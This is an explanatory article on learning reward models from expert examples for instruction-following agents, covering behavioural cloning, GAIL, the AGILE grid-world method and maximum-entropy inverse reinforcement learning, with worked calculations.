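# Reward models learned from expert examples for training instruction-following agents

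## How agents are rewarded for following instructions

An instruction-following agent is a program that takes a request in words, such as "put the red ball in the box", and acts in an environment to carry it out. The environment may be a grid of coloured blocks, a simulated house or a real robot's table. Researchers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward for each attempt and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more frequent. This requires a way to check whether the agent has done what was asked. A programmer can write that check by hand for a few fixed tasks, but it is hard to write one that covers a rich language. Since about 2018, researchers have tried replacing the handwritten check with a reward model, a neural network fitted to examples of instructions an expert has completed. The agent then trains on the network's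 scores.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, which in a grid world means the position of every block and of the agent. The agent takes an action a, such as moving left or picking up a block, and the environment passes to a new state that depends, perhaps with some chance involved, on s and a. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the policy, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in state s. (A robot with a camera has only a partial view of the state, and its policy works from that view.) Each step also yields a reward r, and the return adds up the rewards of a whole episode, counting later ones for less:

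return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward thirty steps away counts about three quarters as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An instruction c is an extra input to both the policy, π(a | s, c), and the reward, r(s, c). The policy depends on c because the agent has to act differently on different requests, and the reward depends on c because the same arrangement of blocks can satisfy one request and fail another. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) call such problems language-conditional, and distinguish them from problems where text, such as a game manual, is only an aid. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 when s is a goal state for c, meaning a state that satisfies the instruction regardless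 of how the agent reached it, and 0 otherwise.

### Why a hand-written reward is an interpreter

A hand-written reward is a program that inspects the environment and computes r(s, c). In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) observed that such a program has to contain a full interpreter of the instruction language, since it must give the right answer for every instruction the agent might receive. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, and extra blue blocks make no difference. On a five-by-five board, four blocks can form an L in 96 ways (eight orientations with twelve positions each), without counting the possible arrangements of blue blocks.

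Nobody would list these cases one by one, so the programmer has to define an L in code. The instruction doesn't specify whether a mirror-image L counts, whether the two arms need different lengths, or whether a fifth red block touching the shape spoils it, so the programmer must decide. The program also needs the exact position and colour of every block, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. Bahdanau and colleagues thought the job was feasible but laborious for instructions like this one. They thought that doing it for unrestricted natural language, which is ambiguous and often leaves things unsaid, would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

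How hard it is to write a reward by hand depends on the instructions. Much earlier work on instruction following used requests like "go to the red hat", for which the reward only has to compare the agent's position with the hat's. The case for learning the reward gets stronger as instructions go beyond naming a destination.

One earlier approach kept a formal language for rewards and learned only the translation from English into it. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, learned this translation from demonstrations of commands, and a planner then worked out the actions. Because the output was a reward rather than a list of movements, the learned model also worked on a robot with a different set of actions. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying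 Granularities*, explain how the translation works. The formal language consists of true-or-false functions such as blockInRoom, which checks whether a given block is inside a given room. A statistical model of the kind built to translate between human languages turns the English sentence into an expression in this language. The expression describes the room as "the room that is blue" rather than "room 1", and a separate module finds out which room is currently blue. Without that step, swapping the colours of two rooms would send the robot to the wrong one.

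Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018) needed less annotation in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*. They showed online workers three pairs of before-and-after pictures and asked for one command that fitted all three. Their parser turned each command into a logical formula. For "go to the chair", the formula is true when the agent is near the object that is both red and a chair. During training, a candidate formula was accepted if it was false in every before-state and true in every after-state, so nobody had to write the correct formula and no planner had to run. On 2,037 commands covering 23 tasks, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82 (a measure combining precision and recall).

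Both systems depend on vocabulary that someone programmed in advance. Williams and colleagues supplied the predicates for colours, object types and four spatial relations, so a command about anything else cannot be mapped to a formula. The L-shape would need a new predicate, which means someone would again have to write a check by hand. Later work still builds on this approach. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns from data what the basic symbols refer to and uses a formal language only for the rules for combining them.

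### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on an expert's recorded actions, without a reward or practice in the environment. The policy learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the action the expert chose in each state the expert visited. A common loss is −log π(a | s, c), averaged over the recordings.

Its weakness is that the policy learns from states the expert visited but must then act in the states its own actions lead to. After one slip the agent may be somewhere no expert ever went, where its training gives it little guidance and another slip is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on the expert's states, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss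 over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a slip at step t can ruin all T − t remaining steps, and adding ε(T − t) over the episode gives roughly εT²/2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, slips that affected only their own step would add at most 0.1 to the loss on average, while the bound allows 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since the loss over T steps cannot exceed T.

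Cloning does perform this badly on some problems. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the data. This reduces the reward lost relative to the expert to about uTε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But the expert has to stay available throughout training.

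Later papers found that the error can grow more slowly or faster than quadratically, depending on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can keep growth linear when the expert is deterministic, the same rule applies at every time step and the policy class contains the expert's policy. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that with continuous actions, such as setting a robot's joint angles, the error can grow exponentially in the length of the episode, even when the physical system is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The older bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the policy can reproduce the expert's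 action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for "left" or "right" but not for a joint angle. In the paper's construction, the recordings fit two different systems, and any sufficiently simple policy that imitates well will destabilise one of them.

These are worst cases, and errors often grow more slowly in practice. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controlling a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, normalised error did not grow with episode length. There are also partial remedies for exponential growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that committing to short sequences of actions at a time avoids it if the system is stable by itself. If the system is not stable, adding noise while the expert demonstrates avoids it, because the recordings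 then include recoveries. So "up to quadratic" is a fair summary for discrete choices such as grid moves, but too optimistic as a guarantee for robot arms.

Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound also covers methods that infer a reward from the same recordings but never let the agent act in the environment. A learned reward alone therefore doesn't protect against drift. The agent also has to practise and be scored in the states its own mistakes lead to.

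### Inferring a reward, and the discriminator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the search as one for a function that gives the expert a high reward and every other policy a lower one. The common maximum-entropy version also favours policies that are as random as the fit allows. Because the inferred reward ranks whole trajectories rather than single decisions, compounding error is much less of a problem. However, many IRL algorithms need a lot of computation because they train a policy on each candidate reward to check whether the expert scores best under it.

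Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, avoids the inner loop by training two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator D(s, a), a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the agent. Here D is always high on expert examples. The discriminator minimises

L = −E_expert[log D(s, a)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_expert and E_agent are averages over the expert's pairs and the agent's. The policy receives the reward

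r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

and training alternates. The agent acts for a while, the discriminator takes a step towards telling the two sets of pairs apart, and the policy takes a step towards higher reward. Ho and Ermon also allow a bonus for randomness in the policy, which they used on only one task.

The original paper has the labels the other way round, so D is high on the agent and the agent minimises log D. This has caused confusion. Bahdanau and colleagues at first took the GAIL reward to be log D, and corrected it to −log(1 − D) in an appendix. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so an agent can gain by prolonging an episode, whereas log D is never positive, which favours ending the episode sooner.

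What the discriminator converges to, for a fixed policy, takes one line of calculus. Let p_expert and p_agent be the frequencies with which the expert and the agent produce a given pair. At that pair the discriminator wants the D that maximises p_expert log D + p_agent log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p_expert/D − p_agent/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent)

and substituting this into the reward gives r = log(1 + p_expert/p_agent). A pair that the expert produces nine times as often as the agent has D = 0.9 and earns about 2.3. If the agent produces it nine times as often, D is 0.1 and the reward about 0.1.

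The reward measures how the expert's behaviour compares with the agent's current behaviour, so it changes as the agent changes. Once the two distributions match, D is one half everywhere and every pair gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69. Training should stop there, because Ho and Ermon show that the procedure minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. But a discriminator saved at that point would be useless for training a new agent, because it gives every pair the same score.

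Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function and gave the imitators only recordings of the experts. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, regardless of the number of recordings. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size they tried, while cloning never got past 60%. On one task, reaching with a simulated arm, cloning did better than GAIL when there were few recordings. GAIL needed little expert data, but it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed in training. Each agent learned a single task, and neither network received an instruction as input.

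A preference reward model learns from human judgements of which behaviour is better, rather than from expert examples. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) argued in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* that this is a slow way to start, because if an agent succeeds once in a thousand trials, an evaluator must watch about a thousand to see one success, and if the evaluator compares failures instead, the agent is still likely to stop improving.

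### Three kinds of expert data

Expert examples differ in how much of the expert's behaviour they record, and this limits what a reward model can learn from them. A goal state records only the result. From many finished Ls, each paired with the instruction, a reward model can learn what an L is without learning to prefer any way of building one. The agent is then free to use its own method, even if the expert had hands and the agent has a gripper. However, the model cannot learn instructions about manner or order, such as "carry the cup without tilting it" or "visit the kitchen first". It can also miss instructions that refer to the initial state. After an agent has obeyed "move the chair nearest the door", a different chair may be the nearest. Williams and colleagues addressed this by interpreting phrases like "the biggest room" in the initial state, which a goal state alone does not include.

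Observation sequences, such as video, show the states the expert passed through but not the actions. A reward model can learn from them the order of the expert's steps and how the expert carried them out, and the expert's controls need not match the agent's. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes an adaptation of GAIL by Torabi and colleagues that learns from such sequences, using a discriminator that compares transitions from one state to the next. The model may also reward incidental features of the expert's route that were not part of the instruction.

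State-action trajectories add the actions. They are the only one of the three kinds that behavioural cloning can use directly, and Ho and Ermon designed GAIL for them. A reward model that takes actions as input can learn to reward fine control. But it also ties the reward to the expert's body, since a motor command for one arm may not work on another, and it may penalise an agent that gets the right result with different actions.

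The choice of data also matters for a larger hope, that learned rewards can help align agents, meaning get them to behave as their users intend. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published in the same year as the L-shape paper, which Jan Leike also co-wrote. In their proposal, a reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and reinforcement learning finds out how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues stated that success was not guaranteed.

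Leike and colleagues list preferences, goal-state examples and demonstrations as possible data for the reward model, but the second assumption helps with some of these more than others. Someone comparing two outcomes only has to recognise the better one, while someone giving a full demonstration has to know how to do the task. Leike and colleagues also expected that agents trained to imitate demonstrations would typically not get far beyond human performance. Goal-state examples fall somewhere in between, because someone has to produce the finished L, but they can push the blocks together by hand or find a picture of one without knowing how the agent will get there.

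## Learning from example goal states in a grid world

In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues published AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference the following year. Its only expert data are goal states, each paired with the instruction it satisfies. AGILE trains a reward model to recognise goal states and, at the same time, trains a policy using the reward model's outputs as rewards. The agent's own attempts serve as the reward model's examples of failure, which becomes a problem as the agent improves, because more and more of those attempts succeed.

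### The grid and its instructions

The test environment, GridLU, is a walled five-by-five grid. Its name recalls SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early program for understanding language about a world of blocks. Blocks in GridLU are circles, triangles or squares, coloured red, blue or green. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions, wait, or interact, which picks up a block or drops the one it is carrying. While carrying a block, it cannot enter an occupied cell. The policy and the reward model both receive the whole grid as a small colour image. The agent's marker changes colour when it holds a block, so the image shows the full state of the environment.

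The instructions are formulas. "Put a red circle north of a blue square" reads:

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))

In the first set of tasks, GridLU-Relations, blocks can be described by colour, by shape or by both, which makes 15 descriptions. Combining these with five relations (north, south, east, west and same location) gives 990 instructions, of which 150 relate the agent to a block and 840 relate one block to another. Each scene contains the blocks the instruction needs plus one more as a distraction.

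Even this small language needs interpreting. For example, a block in the top right corner might or might not count as north of a block in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "north" would mean the cell immediately above. They hand-coded a reward using this definition, then used it to train ordinary agents for comparison and to measure success. AGILE had no access to that reward during training and had to learn the meaning of "north" from pictures of finished tasks.

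The policy and the reward model are both built from small modules, one for each of 12 words, and the instruction's formula determines how the modules connect. For the instruction above, the "circle" module processes the image and passes its output to the "red" module, "square" passes its output to "blue", and the "north" module combines the two results. The two networks share no weights.

### Training the two networks together

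The reward model D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s is a goal state for instruction c. Its positive examples come from the fixed expert dataset. Its negative examples are the states the agent visits, each stored with the instruction the agent was following, so they don't need to be collected separately. The buffer holds the most recent 100,000 pairs, or about 3,300 episodes of 30 steps, so the negatives reflect the agent's recent behavior.

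The reward model minimises the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier with two classes:

L = −E_data[log D(c, g)] − E_buffer[log(1 − D(c, s))]

Here g is a goal state from the expert dataset and s is a state from the buffer. The first term pushes scores up on the expert's examples, and the second pushes them down on the agent's states. The policy then receives the reward

r(c, s) = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

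at every step. Episodes run to their full length even if the agent finishes early, so speed pays. An agent that reaches a goal state at step 10 of 30 and leaves it undisturbed collects 21 rewards, while one that gets there at step 25 collects 6. The policy's objective is the discounted return, with γ = 0.99, plus a small bonus for randomness that keeps it exploring.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained the policy with Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), an algorithm in which several workers act in separate copies of the environment and update one shared policy. After every 15 steps, a worker compares the rewards it received with the predictions of a learned baseline, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. Fifteen workers trained the policy. A sixteenth used its experience to train the reward model instead, updating it once every 15 steps, so the reward model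 kept changing while the policy learned from it. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to cap the size of the reward model's weights. Any other reinforcement learning algorithm could replace A3C, since AGILE changes only where the reward comes from.

AGILE's design is close to GAIL's, with three differences. Both of AGILE's networks take the instruction as an input, so a single reward model serves all 990 instructions, whereas GAIL learns one task. AGILE's discriminator takes only states as input, not pairs of states and actions, so it cannot favour the expert's way of reaching a result. Finally, AGILE's policy receives a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a logarithmic one.

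That logarithm is −log(1 − D), not the log D that Bahdanau and colleagues first gave. When a state's score rises from 0.01 to 0.1, log D increases by 2.3 but −log(1 − D) increases by only about 0.1. For a rise from 0.9 to 0.99, the figures are reversed. So log D mostly separates bad states from very bad ones, while GAIL's actual reward mostly separates good states from excellent ones. AGILE's thresholded reward changes only when the score crosses 0.5, so neither rise affects it. Evidence that log D makes a poor reward is therefore not evidence against GAIL.

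### Removing the agent's successes from the negatives

Training treats everything in the buffer as a failure. This is nearly true at first, because an untrained agent seldom completes an instruction. As the policy improves, the buffer contains more false negatives, which are successes mislabelled as failures. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a finished task a score of 0.9. As an expert example, that state adds −log 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss. If the agent produces the same state, it is labelled a failure and adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3. The loss then pushes the model to lower its score for a correct result.

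AGILE addresses this problem by guessing which of the agent's states are successes and leaving them out of the negatives. It scores a sample of states from the buffer with the reward model, discards the highest-scoring 1 − ρ, and uses the remaining share ρ as negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues call ρ the anticipated negative rate because it is a guess at how much of the agent's experience is failure. When ρ = 100%, no states are discarded.

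In GridLU, each update used 256 examples, half positive and half negative, and the best setting was ρ = 25%. Under the definition of ρ in the paper's main text, getting 128 negatives requires sampling 512 states and discarding the 384 with the highest scores. The pseudocode in the appendix instead samples 128/(1 − ρ) states, or about 171. Discarding the top 75% of those would leave about 43 negatives rather than 128. The formula would give 128 only if ρ were the share discarded, which contradicts the definition, so it is probably a slip. The correct sample size is 128/ρ.

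The filter discards 75% of each sample, so it can keep all goal states out of the negatives only if they make up no more than 75% of the agent's experience. If an agent finishes every task in 6 steps and spends the other 24 steps of the episode in the goal state, goal states make up 80% of its experience, and a sample of 512 contains about 410 of them. Even if the reward model ranks them all at the top, the filter removes only 384, leaving about 26 among the 128 negatives. If the agent finishes in 3 steps, goal states make up 90% of its experience, and about 77 of the 128 negatives are goal states.

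This does more harm the less varied the agent's successes are. Suppose the instruction has ten goal states, all equally common in the expert data, and the agent in the 80% example always ends in the same one. That state makes up 10% of the positives and about 20% of the negatives. An ideal discriminator, D = p_expert/(p_expert + p_agent), would give it a score of 0.1/0.3, or one third. This is below the threshold, so the agent now gets no reward for a correct result that earned it full reward when it was slower. If the agent had spread its successes evenly over all ten goal states, each would make up only 2% of the negatives and score about 0.83.

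A rough calculation suggests why 25% suited GridLU. Two random cells on a five-by-five grid are 3.2 moves apart on average, so walking to a block, picking it up, carrying it to its destination and dropping it takes eight or nine steps. An agent that does this efficiently and then leaves the blocks alone spends a little over 70% of a 30-step episode in goal states. Discarding 75% of the states is just enough to exclude those goal states. Longer tasks or shorter episodes would need a different value.

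A small ρ also has a drawback. An unskilled agent's highest-scoring states are often near misses, such as a red circle on the wrong side of the blue square. The reward model could learn most from these negatives, but the filter discards them along with the real successes. Bahdanau and colleagues found that with larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ at 25%, performance stayed stable.

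They recommend tuning ρ separately for each task. But tuning requires a measure of success, which the hand-written reward provided on GridLU-Relations. Someone using AGILE because they have no such reward would have to judge episodes by eye or reuse a value of ρ from a similar task.

### Results on spatial relations

With ρ at 25%, AGILE's agent carried out 99.5% of the instructions in GridLU-Relations, where success meant that the episode's last state satisfied the hand-written reward. An agent trained with the same A3C algorithm on the hand-written reward learned the task less easily. It caught up only when Bahdanau and colleagues also trained it on reward prediction, in which the agent replays the states just before a reward and predicts whether the reward will come. It then reached 99.9%, so on this task training on a reward learned from examples worked nearly as well as training on the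 hand-written one.

The module structure helped, but AGILE also worked without it. Bahdanau and colleagues tried a more general pair of networks that took the formula as a plain sequence of symbols. The resulting agent reached 97.5% and learned almost as fast as an agent with the same architecture that had both the true reward and reward prediction.

AGILE needed many examples, considering how simple the instructions are. With 8,000 goal states, about eight per instruction, the agent succeeded in more than half of episodes. The best performance required about 130,000, or roughly 130 per instruction. For this comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues reported the highest success rate each agent reached at any point in training. This makes the smaller datasets look somewhat better than they would in practice, because without a hand-written reward nobody would know when to stop training.

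They also withheld 10% of the instructions from both the expert data and the agent's practice. The trained agent did as well on these as on the ones it had practised. Since it could not have memorised them, it must have learned something about the parts of an instruction and how they combine. However, the withheld instructions were new combinations of familiar words. The modular networks were also given the grammar of each instruction, which made the test easier than it would be for an agent that had to discover the grammar itself.

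Bahdanau and colleagues also checked the reward model against the hand-written reward during training. The model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. Its rate of false negatives, where it failed to reward a real goal state, stayed below 3% throughout, but its false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ.

Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these early mistakes helped the agent, and that this may be why AGILE learned faster than plain A3C on the true reward. An untrained agent learns almost nothing from a reward given only for a perfect result. If the reward model has so far learned only that the red circle and the blue square touch in every example of "red circle north of blue square", it rewards the agent for bringing the two together on any side. This is much easier to achieve by accident, and the agent soon learns to do it often. The buffer then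 fills with more pairs touching on the wrong side than the filter removes, so the reward model has to learn the difference between north and south to lower its loss. The reward becomes stricter as the agent becomes more skilled, which amounts to a curriculum.

The threshold of 0.5 adds to this early leniency. The reward model trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but an agent early in training rarely reaches goal states. If the blocks touch in every expert example and in 4% of the agent's states, an ideal discriminator that detects only whether they touch scores those states 1/1.04, or 0.96, even though most of them have the circle on the wrong side.

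The idea of a helpful curriculum fits the results, but Bahdanau and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis. A direct test would compare agents whose rewards differ only in the number of early false positives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports contrary evidence from a different setting, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using simulated reward models with deliberate faults. False positives slowed learning considerably and did more harm than giving no instruction reward, which is equivalent to missing every success. However, the simulated models followed fixed rules, so the agent could keep collecting the same undeserved reward. In AGILE, an agent that exploits a mistake also produces the negative examples that correct it. Whether false positives help or harm learning may therefore depend on how long they last.

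Designers of more recent robot systems have mostly tried to avoid false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a large vision-language model watches a video of a robot's attempt and judges whether it succeeded. A plain yes-or-no answer let through too many false positives, so the system counts an attempt as a success only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. A stricter threshold like this loses some correct rewards, and it would also remove some of the early rewards that may have helped AGILE's agent.

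### Separating what is asked from how it is done

*Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, an earlier version of the work by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, appeared at an ICLR workshop in May 2018. The distinction in its title motivates the design, in which the reward model learns what goal an instruction describes and the policy learns how to reach it. Bahdanau and colleagues expected knowledge of the goal to carry over better to new circumstances. For example, a red circle above a blue square looks the same however it got there, but the moves needed to produce that arrangement depend on what is in the way.

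They tested this by training both networks as usual and then making red squares impossible to move. Almost every instruction was still possible, though some now required a different approach. To put a red square north of a blue circle, for example, the agent now had to bring the circle to the square. On instructions that mention a red square, the policy's success rate dropped from 98% to 52%. Bahdanau and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained the policy in the changed world using the reward model's scores. Success rose to 69.3% with no new expert examples.

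The policy thus recovered a little over a third of its lost performance, which shows that the reward model still gave useful guidance when the old behaviour no longer worked. The success rate alone cannot explain why the recovery was only partial. The frozen reward model may have scored some unfamiliar states incorrectly, or the policy's old behaviour may have been hard to unlearn.

This reuse depends on the filter, which keeps most of the agent's successes out of the negative examples. The reward model can therefore still distinguish goal states from other states when the agent is nearly perfect, and it remains useful after training. Without the filter, its scores would tend towards uniform, like those of a GAIL discriminator whose agent has matched the expert.

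The training doesn't guarantee this, though. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) objected in *From Language to Goals* that a new policy trained in a new environment with a discriminator like AGILE's won't necessarily behave like the expert. Freezing the reward model also removes a safeguard. While both networks are learning, any state that wrongly earns a reward ends up in the buffer, where it can serve as a negative example. Once the reward model is frozen, a policy that finds such a state can collect the reward indefinitely.

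Some robot researchers freeze the model before the agent starts learning and choose the negatives carefully to make up for the lost safeguard. In *PAKT* (2026), a person steers the robot through short trials and holds down a button whenever the task is complete, which labels about 1,500 images as successes and 3,000 as failures for each task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a part only halfway into its slot. Because the classifier is then frozen, the learning agent's successful attempts never enter its training data, and the problem that AGILE's filter addresses does not arise. However, a person has to anticipate the mistakes that a learning agent might make, whereas AGILE collects them automatically.

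### Building shapes without a hand-written reward

GridLU-Relations had a hand-written reward, which made comparison easy, but AGILE is meant for tasks without one. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore chose not to write a reward for a second set of tasks, GridLU-Arrangements. The agent had to arrange four blocks into one of nine named forms, such as a square, a line or a snake. An instruction could also specify a colour, which made 36 instructions in all.

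The nine forms together have about 390 million goal states. A two-by-two square, for example, fits on the grid in 16 places and comes in three colours. The agent can stand in any of 25 cells, and four blocks of another colour can occupy the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways, with two colours to choose from. Multiplying these gives 14.4 million goal states for the square. AGILE trained on 100,000 of the 390 million, about one in 3,900, so the reward model had to recognise forms in arrangements it had almost never seen.

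A program generated these examples by placing, turning, reflecting and recolouring each form at random. Writing such a program takes some of the same knowledge as writing a reward, and Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that they could have written a reward by hand here. They suggest that in real use, people could find or label pictures of finished arrangements. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a loosely defined shape from examples, but does not measure how much work the method saves.

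Half of the episodes began with four blocks of one colour scattered over the grid. The other half began with eight blocks, four in each of two colours, and the instruction specified which colour to use. Since no program could check the results, people looked at the final state of 200 episodes and decided whether the agent had made the right shape. The agent succeeded in 58% of episodes overall, with 92% success when there were four blocks and 24% when there were eight.

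Bahdanau and colleagues attributed the failures to crowding. With eight blocks, the agent usually began to build the right arrangement, but blocks of the other colour got in its way and it could not recover. This is plausible under the grid's rules, because an agent carrying a block has to go around every occupied cell and would sometimes have to clear a space first. If they are right, the failures came more from how the agent acted than from what the reward model had learned. However, they could not measure the reward model's accuracy here as they had on GridLU-Relations, so their explanation rests on observing the agent's behaviour.

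How they chose the final agent also leaves some doubt. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model for each level, saved copies during training, and kept the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own reward model. This needs no outside check, so anyone using AGILE on a real task could do the same. But it favours lenient reward models as well as good policies, because a policy that makes the wrong shape can still be chosen if its reward model accepts that shape. The 92% success rate with four blocks shows that this did not ruin performance on the easier episodes.

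### Conditions that made the task easier

GridLU avoids several difficulties that a reward model for a robot would face. The image always shows the whole grid, so no block can be out of sight or hidden behind another. The expert's and the agent's images also show the same kind of scene, drawn in the same way. If the expert's photographs showed a tidy table and the agent's camera always caught part of its own gripper, a reward model could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting the gripper, without learning anything about the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that in a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's own position, training would have to make the agent ignore differences in viewpoint and any visible parts of its body.

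The language is artificial as well. A grammar generated every instruction in GridLU-Relations from a vocabulary of 12 words, with no misspellings or synonyms. AGILE also worked well with networks that read instructions as plain sequences, which suggests that it does not need a known grammar, but people's requests are worded in far more varied ways than these instructions.

A single image can also show the goal of every instruction. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, noted the same of earlier work on imitation with instructions in general. Their counterexample, "pick up a box in front of you", refers to the initial state, so a reward model needs a memory of the whole episode to judge it. They built such a model and also developed a different way to reduce false negatives.

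Practice in a simulated grid is also fast. Each agent on GridLU-Relations trained for 500 million steps, which would take a single robot almost sixteen years at one action per second. A richer simulation avoids those years of robot time but brings back the problems of viewpoint and of objects out of sight. A version of AGILE scored poorly when Fu and colleagues tried it in simulated houses.

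## Inverse reinforcement learning in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues ran AGILE in those houses to compare it with their own method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). AGILE trains a classifier on pictures of finished tasks, while LC-RL applies inverse reinforcement learning to whole demonstrations, including the expert's actions. Fu and colleagues argue for learning a reward rather than a policy, using the command "go to the fruit bowl" as an example. A fruit-bowl detector would be a valid reward for this command in any house, but a policy has to follow a different route in each one. An agent that has the reward can find the route itself.

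### The maximum-entropy model

LC-RL builds on a model from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Real drivers don't always take the best route, so the model assumes that the expert picks whole trajectories at random, with better ones more likely:

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its return, and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and raising a trajectory's return by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the fact that, among all distributions that match the expert's average behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences that the data don't call for. (The formula is exact when actions have certain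 outcomes. LC-RL uses a variant, maximum causal entropy, that also allows for chance.)

Scoring whole trajectories gives different probabilities from scoring one decision at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. A model that splits the probability evenly at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model, which scores whole routes, gives each a third. On 7,403 taxi trips held out for testing, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's route in 53% of trips. The figure was 51% for the best junction-by-junction model and 43% for predicting the fastest route.

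To fit the model, one looks for the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. For a single demonstration,

log p(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z

The gradient of the first term is ∇r_θ(τ). The gradient of the second is an average over all trajectories, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(r_θ(τ′)) ∇r_θ(τ′) = Σ p(τ′) ∇r_θ(τ′)

Averaging over the demonstrations and grouping the terms by state and action, with discounting left out, gives

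gradient = Σ (ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a)

where ρ_expert(s, a) is how often the expert takes action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) is the same count for the policy that is optimal under the current reward (with a bonus for randomness). The update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than that policy, and lowers it where the expert goes less often.

### A house with three rooms

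In one example, a house has a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen in a row. The agent starts in the hall and makes two moves. On each move, it either stays where it is or steps into a neighbouring room, then earns the reward of the room it is in. An expert told to go to the kitchen steps into it on the first move and stays there on the second.

With all rewards at zero, each of the seven possible trajectories has probability 1/7. The model's average visits come from counting where the moves end in these trajectories. With a step size of 1, the first update is the expert's visits minus these averages.

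| Room | Expert's visits | Model's visits at first | Reward after one update | Model's visits after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 2 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Hall | 0 | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.20 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.05 |

One update raises the probability of the expert's trajectory from 14% to 79%. The next update adds only 0.25 to the kitchen's reward, because the model already visits the kitchen 1.75 times out of 2. As the policy approaches the expert's behaviour, the updates shrink towards zero and the reward settles at values that produce that behaviour.

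The hall gets a lower reward than the bedroom only because it is in the middle of the house, where more trajectories pass. The next update widens the gap. The gap does no harm to a planner, which heads for the kitchen anyway, but such accidental differences matter later for an agent that learns by trial and error.

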